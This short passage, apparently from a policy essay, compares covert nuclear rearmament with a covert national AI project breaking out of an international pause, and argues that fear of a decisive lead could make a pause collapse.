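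Secret nuclear rearmament becomes slower over time if former nuclear states let their skills fade, while a secret AI project becomes faster as compute grows and methods improve. Unless governments limit chips, AI breakout could at some point become the more dangerous of the two, though there is no good way to predict when.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that a temporary lead would be decisive, for instance by letting a country disable its rival's data centres. Governments could not safely test this assumption, so a cautious one might restart AI development on weak evidence that its rival was cheating, causing the pause to collapse openly even though no breakout had occurred.
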